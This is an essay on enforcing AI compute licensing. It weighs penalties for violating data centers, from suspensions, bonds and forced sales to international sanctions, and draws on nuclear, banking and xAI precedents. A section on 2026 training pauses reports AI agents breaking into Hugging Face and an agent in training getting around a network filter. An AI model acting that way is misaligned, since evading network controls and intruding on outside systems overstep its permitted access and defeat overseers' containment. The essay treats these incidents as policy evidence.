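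The proposal's author replies that competition would also concentrate power, in whichever company or country builds advanced AI first, and that an international body would at least have rules and many overseers. This is a fair point against unregulated competition, but a weaker one against private licensing, which would leave the chips with several companies and give the regulator no models of its own. A licensing authority could still abuse its power to close a site, but would find it harder to use the site for its own purposes.

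A national public monopoly would be easier to set up than an international one, and in a democracy the courts and the legislature could restrain it. Those checks wouldn't protect other countries, which might reasonably see the monopoly as a military project. An international authority would need a court of its own. The Coal and Steel Community had one, where companies could challenge decisions that affected them. The IOCCR proposal borrows the Community's strong executive and its parliament's power to dismiss the leaders, but doesn't mention a court.

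## Whether a regulator would revoke the licence of a data center worth tens of billions

Private licensing avoids putting every large cluster under one authority, but it works only if operators believe they could lose their licences. Closing a large data center would idle billions of dollars' worth of equipment and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. An operator might therefore expect a regulator to threaten to permanently withdraw its licence but then impose a lesser penalty.

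### The choice after a violation

The regulator first grants a licence and warns the operator that training a forbidden model will lead to the licence being revoked. The operator then builds the site, signs up customers and decides whether to obey. If it disobeys and inspectors find out, the regulator must either close the site or settle for a milder response.

An operator that thinks ahead will expect the regulator to close its site after a violation only if closure would then harm the regulator less than leniency. The original warning does little to change that expectation, because the regulator can always back down.

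A regulator can refuse a licence before construction without taking anything away from anybody. Closing a running data center wastes everything it could still produce, and the owner's lenders, employees, customers and local government will all object. If Amazon broke the rules at its New Carlisle data center, for example, revoking the licence would also harm Anthropic, which uses the site, and everyone who relies on Anthropic's models.

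The government may also want to use the site itself. When a civil rights group sued xAI over the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and submitted a Pentagon declaration that the "continued operation and availability" of xAI's model was "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mondaq's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. Rivalry with China adds to the pressure to keep such sites running. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

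Leniency has downsides too, and they are greatest when the violation is obviously dangerous. If inspectors found a company training a model that they thought could kill millions of people, few governments would let the data center's value stop them from revoking its licence. But many violations would look much less alarming. A training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably produce a model weaker than the best ones the public already uses. An official would have to close a working data center over a model that seemed harmless, and closing it wouldn't get rid of the model.

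The regulator also has a reputation to protect. If it oversees 99 sites, leniency at one will encourage violations at the other 98. This is a good reason to be strict early on, while the regulator is still building that reputation. The reason is weaker if a few companies own most of the sites, because each company can then argue that its own case is exceptional.

### What idle time costs

An operator with no strong feelings about risk would compare the gain from a violation with this expected loss:

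expected loss = chance of detection × chance that the regulator acts × cost of the penalty

Suppose inspectors are certain to detect a violation at a $40 billion site, and the operator writes the site off evenly over five years. Each idle day then costs about $22 million. If the operator sees a 1 percent chance of revocation, its expected loss is $0.4 billion. If it sees a 50 percent chance of a 90-day suspension, its expected loss is nearly $1 billion. The milder penalty deters more because the operator thinks the regulator is more likely to use it.

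The assumed $40 billion is close to published estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the capital cost of that site at $35.8 billion in August, when it had 946 megawatts of power for computing, and projected $58 billion for early 2027. At the same cost per megawatt, the 1,246 megawatts that Epoch estimated in late November would have cost about $47 billion.

Writing off the whole site over five years is crude, because buildings outlast chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. A later Epoch AI model, which uses different lifespans for hardware and buildings and adds financing and running costs, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion a year. Under the model's assumptions, electricity is only about $0.6 billion of that, so the owner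 would save little by switching the chips off.

| Basis | Loss per idle day | 50% chance of a 90-day suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed $40 billion site, five years | $22 million | $0.99 billion |
| Colossus 2 in August, $35.8 billion, five years | $20 million | $0.88 billion |
| Colossus 2 in late November, about $47 billion, five years | $26 million | $1.16 billion |
| Epoch's one-gigawatt model | $23 million | $1.05 billion |
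| The same model, hardware lasts three years | $36 million | $1.60 billion |
| The same model, hardware lasts seven years | $19 million | $0.86 billion |
| Anthropic's payments to SpaceX | $41 million | $1.85 billion |

The last row uses a market price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing resources through May 2029. Lost income is a better measure of what a suspension would cost than the write-off, which the owner bears whether the chips run or not. But the payment isn't an exact price for Colossus 2, because SpaceX also uses that site itself and has other data centers near Memphis. Either party can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so in a long suspension SpaceX might lose the customer as well as three months' income.

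The milder penalty, suspension, deters more than revocation only if revocation is very unlikely. For the assumed $40 billion site, the two would deter equally if the probability of revocation were 2.5 percent, and at 5 percent revocation would deter about twice as much. An operator with heavy debts might fear revocation more than these averages suggest, since it could go bankrupt. But revocation wouldn't cost the owner the full $40 billion if it could sell the chips. If hardware made up the same share of the cost as in Epoch's typical site, and the owner sold it for half price, the loss would be about $26 billion.

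A suspension can also deter only so much. Even if it were certain, 90 idle days would cost the owner of the $40 billion site about $2 billion. That should be enough to deter late reports or a few hundred undeclared chips, but it might not deter a company from training a better model than the rules allow. A developer that has agreed to pay $45 billion for three years of computing presumably expects its models to earn more than that. The regulator would have to take away the gain too, by ordering the company to delete the forbidden model and barring every licensed facility from running it. The approved-model lists described earlier could help enforce that, provided nobody had already copied the model to an unlicensed site.

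### Closing nuclear plants and limiting a bank

Other regulators' records suggest they can impose heavy costs on large companies without revoking licences. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the undamaged first reactor shut until 1985. In March 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania nuclear plant, to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant didn't restart until 1989.

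Both owners kept their licences, but years without income from a reactor are a severe penalty. So a large sunk investment doesn't by itself stop a regulator from closing a plant. Closure was easier because both plants supplied a regional grid, so customers could get electricity from elsewhere. The commission could also point to an accident at one site and sleeping operators at the other, which the public could understand much more easily than a training run that used too many FLOP.

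In February 2018 the Federal Reserve penalized Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, without closing it. The Fed limited the bank's growth until the bank improved its governance and risk management. According to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025), the order followed abuses that harmed millions of customers. House Financial Services Committee Democrats, citing the Fed's original announcement, wrote in a letter that the bank was also to replace four directors that year.

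The limit on Wells Fargo's assets lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed it in June 2025, after the bank had made the required improvements and an outside reviewer had checked them. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026, after a second outside review, and wrote that the improvements had "spanned nearly a decade". Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the limit an "unprecedented punishment".

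The Fed could keep the limit in place for so long partly because customers didn't lose their accounts. It also helped that the limit stayed until the bank met the conditions, so officials who wanted to be lenient had to act to end it. But the limit didn't guarantee good behavior in every part of the bank. The House Democrats' letter lists other enforcement actions, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients.

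A similar limit on adding chips could hurt an AI company sooner than it hurt Wells Fargo. If the record capacity of a single site keeps doubling every seven months, a company that matched the leader but then couldn't grow for two years would end up with about a tenth of the leader's capacity. A treaty would probably slow everyone's growth, which would weaken the penalty. A limit on growth also doesn't contain a dangerous site, since the chips already there could still finish a forbidden run.

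### The turbines at xAI's data centers

xAI's data centers in and around Memphis are a more direct test, although the dispute is about air pollution. At the first site, Colossus 1, xAI began operating in June 2024 with as many as 35 gas turbines and no air permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose account appears in IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. A year later the center warned that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. xAI then removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI* reports.

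xAI used turbines again at Colossus 2, and put them across the state line in Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator accepted that they needed no permit because they were mobile and temporary. Each turbine sits on a trailer, but weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. The number rose from 27 to 57 by mid-May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration defends Musk’s xAI data centers in court cver gas turbines*, and IBTimes Australia reports 59 by July.

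The NAACP sued in April 2026. Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case on October 19, and xAI's request on October 30. She found that the turbines weren't mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. At that point she had not yet ruled on whether to stop the turbines while the case continued. On November 30 the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

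Colossus 2 kept growing during the lawsuit. Epoch AI estimates that its electrical power for computing increased by almost a third between August and late November. Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that xAI agreed in the summer to remove 69 turbines over the next year as it builds a permanent power plant. So outside pressure has had some effect, but the company has had time to replace the turbines without closing the site.

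Mississippi decided that xAI didn't need a permit, so there was none to revoke. Mondaq distinguishes this from ordinary enforcement discretion, in which an agency accepts that a company has a duty but chooses not to enforce it. A safety regulator under political pressure could likewise avoid finding a violation by defining a forbidden run as a "test" or counting linked clusters separately. Precise definitions in the law would make this harder.

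The lawsuit was possible because the Clean Air Act lets citizens enforce it when officials don't. The Justice Department argued that such suits can be "overly burdensome regulation" and that it had the power to end this one. David Uhlmann, a former enforcement official at the Environmental Protection Agency, warned in the Hindustan Times article that if the department had that power, any administration could protect the industries it favored.

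A safety law could also let outsiders sue, so that one friendly official couldn't excuse a violation. But while people who live near turbines can point to the air they breathe, almost nobody could prove an injury from a forbidden training run, even though it puts everyone at risk. American courts might therefore refuse to hear such a case. The law might work better if it gave the right to sue to state governments, or to a separate public body with access to the inspection records.

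### Withholding the next permit

A regulator can often put pressure on an operator by refusing its next permit while leaving the existing one in place. Texas used a power of this kind in 2026, when it paused grid approvals. A company waiting for a grid connection loses time and future income, but its current customers keep their service.

Withholding a permit is easier than withdrawing one, but officials still have to be willing to do it. Colossus 2 would have been a good candidate. Two more buildings should raise its capacity to 1.7 gigawatts, according to Skidmore, and officials could have required the removal of the disputed turbines before approving more power. Instead, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines in March, while the temporary ones were still running, and upheld that permit in November, after the judge's ruling.

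The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, has connected Colossus 2 to its grid. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said this would provide almost a gigawatt, though the authority didn't confirm the figure. If he is right, a court could now stop many of the turbines without closing the data center, which makes the threat of enforcement more believable.

A licensing authority could gain leverage by approving large sites in stages, for example 200 megawatts at a time, and inspecting each stage before approving the next. An operator that wanted to reach 1.7 gigawatts would need nine approvals, and would have a reason to behave well before each one. After the last approval, the regulator would lose this leverage, unless the owner wanted to replace its chips with newer ones. Licences that expire every few years wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because refusing to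 renew one would close the site and cut off its customers, just as revoking it would.

### The training pauses of 2026

Stopping one kind of work at a data center costs less than closing it, and AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company put a two-week pause on some of the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

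In September, OpenAI went further after an agent in training got around a network filter. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

Leaving a $40 billion site completely idle for two weeks would cost about $300 million. The August pauses presumably cost far less per site, because the companies could reassign the training chips to serving customers or to other research. The pauses show that a large developer can stop a category of training and stay in business. A regulator that ordered a similar pause could therefore cite them as good evidence against a company's claim that it would be ruined.

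The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to an order, because both companies chose what to stop and when to start again, and both had just had embarrassing security failures. A company that had deliberately started a forbidden run would have more to lose by stopping. It might fight the order in court while the run continued, and at a very large site the run could finish before the first hearing.

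### Penalties that a regulator would use

A regulator with several penalties available can punish a site without closing it. The figures below assume the same $40 billion site, with half of its chips used for training.

| Penalty | Cost to the owner | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Halt one workload | Depends on the work | Affects only the customer who ran it |
| No new chips until the operator fixes the problem | Lost growth | None at first |
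| No training for 90 days | Up to $1 billion | Finished models keep running |
| Loss of a $2 billion bond | $2 billion | None |
| Closure for 90 days | About $2 billion | They have to go elsewhere for three months |
| Forced sale at half price | $20 billion | A short interruption if the sale goes well |
| Permanent closure | Up to $40 billion, less what the chips sell for | They have to go elsewhere for good |

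The law should set out in advance which penalty each violation brings and how quickly repeated violations lead to the next penalty. A deliberate run above the ceiling should bring one of the heavier penalties, even for a first offense. Otherwise, a company could decide that a forbidden run is worth a lighter penalty.

#### Bonds and automatic triggers

A bond is money that the operator deposits before opening and loses if it breaks the rules, so the regulator doesn't have to close the data center or collect a fine from an unwilling company. To deter an operator that expects to gain $1 billion by breaking the rules and sees a 50 percent chance of losing the bond, the bond would have to exceed $2 billion, or 5 percent of the cost of the site. At the same percentage, the bond for 1,000 H100s would be about $1.6 million, so a proportional bond wouldn't shut out small operators.

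Officials might still hesitate to take a $2 billion bond from a powerful company, so an independent trustee could hold the money and pay it out when an inspection panel reports certain facts. A bond also can't easily match the gain from a very valuable model, and a larger bond would be expensive for operators that comply.

Automatic triggers would reduce the courage a regulator needs to act. The law could require a suspension if an operator refused access to inspectors, ran chips on an unmetered power supply or failed to produce a set share of its records. The regulator or a court could lift the suspension, but someone would have to sign and explain the decision. The Fed's limit on Wells Fargo worked similarly once it was in place.

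The trigger has to be something that rarely happens by accident. Even the most accurate power monitor described earlier would raise thousands of false alarms a day at a large site, so a single alarm can't be the trigger. Each day of mistaken closure would cost the $40 billion site $22 million, and after a few such days the legislature would probably abolish the trigger. A short automatic halt to training while inspectors investigate would make mistakes much cheaper.

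#### A substitute operator and spare capacity

A regulator could also remove the operator and keep the data center open. American bank regulators do something similar when they take over a failing bank and sell it, and customers often lose access to their money for no more than a few days. Another cloud company could run the site temporarily while the owner looked for a buyer.

The threat of revocation would be much more believable if it meant a forced sale. An operator that sees a 1 percent chance of losing a $40 billion data center entirely has an expected loss of $0.4 billion. If revocation instead meant a sale at half price, and the operator therefore put the probability at 10 percent, its expected loss would rise to $2 billion, even though the most it could lose would fall to $20 billion.

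Few companies could take over a site like Colossus 2, and most of those compete with its owner or its customers. A substitute operator would need the building's plans, passwords and some of its staff on the first day, so the licence should require the owner to prepare a handover in advance. Appointing a substitute also works better for a cloud provider than for a developer with its own site, such as Meta. The substitute could run the developer's machines, but would need the developer's cooperation to keep the developer's services going.

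Customers could move elsewhere if there were enough spare capacity. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing and typically draw 60 to 80 percent of it. That leaves 3.1 to 6.3 gigawatts unused, and even the low figure is more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. But unused power doesn't mean that chips are available to customers. Epoch attributes it to idle time and maintenance, and a company may need its idle chips again at the busiest hour of the day.

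A dedicated reserve would be more reliable. One large enough to replace all of Colossus 2 would cost about $55 billion to build at Epoch's typical price, but the regulator could choose to protect only important services. The chatbot in the earlier example needs at most about 17,000 H100s, or a little over 1 percent of Colossus 2. Those chips would cost around $530 million, which large licensees could share. Customers would also have to keep an up-to-date copy of their software at a second site and practice moving to it.

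#### Halting one workload

Most of these problems become smaller if the regulator can stop a single job. A cloud provider can already close one customer's account without affecting other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that reliable checks on what each chip is doing would let permitted work continue and make a complete shutdown unnecessary. They expect this to make governments more willing to adopt an agreement.

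If the operator is the violator, the regulator can't rely on the operator's software to stop the job. It would need inspectors on site who can switch off particular racks, or controls on the chips that the operator can't override. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, which chipmakers have resisted. As a backup, the regulator could still cut power to the whole building, though if the site has its own turbines and batteries, those would have to be cut off too.

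A halt is also useful only while the training run is in progress. For a run that takes half an hour, the regulator needs authority over the finished model and the power to penalize the company.

### When a government breaks the rules

Under an international agreement, the government that licenses a data center may itself want the forbidden model. The company would then have little to fear from its regulator, and bonds or forced sales would be useless because the government could return the money or refuse to carry out the sale.

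A government could also protect a company less openly. In the turbine case, Mississippi decided that xAI needed no permit, and the federal government then tried to end the lawsuit. A country that treated a training run the same way could tell inspectors that the company had obeyed national law. The treaty would therefore have to hold each government responsible for what its companies do, and let inspectors use the treaty's definitions instead of national ones.

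Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for finding secret violations don't prevent open ones. They would respond to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these fail, countries could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. These responses escalate like those for companies, but the steps take much longer. A very large site could finish a forbidden run within hours or days, while sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, so members would have to agree on the first sanctions in advance and make them automatic.

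The threat to stop supplying chips to a country that buys them abroad is fairly believable, because the supplier can sell them to someone else and so loses little. But cutting off supply wouldn't stop a government from using the chips it already had.

The United States and China are a harder case, since each would have a veto on the draft agreement's Executive Council. If one of them started a forbidden run, the other could impose trade sanctions that would hurt both economies. It could also sabotage or bomb the data center, which might start a war between nuclear powers. Like revoking a $40 billion licence, carrying out these threats would do great damage, so the violator might not believe them.

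The other power could also resume training. This threat is credible because a country whose rival has just broken the agreement has a strong reason to do so. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders who suspect a secret project may consider abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. But carrying out the threat would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent. The United States would also fear the threat less than China would, as long as the largest data centers are American.

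Smaller violations are easier to answer proportionately. If the United States refused inspectors access to one data center, China could refuse access to a site of similar size until the Americans let inspectors in. If one side declared 10,000 chips late, the other could delay declaring the same number. Each response would be easy to carry out and reverse, so the other side would expect it. But both governments could lose track of more and more chips during a long dispute, and the draft agreement gives them no neutral judge who could end the dispute.
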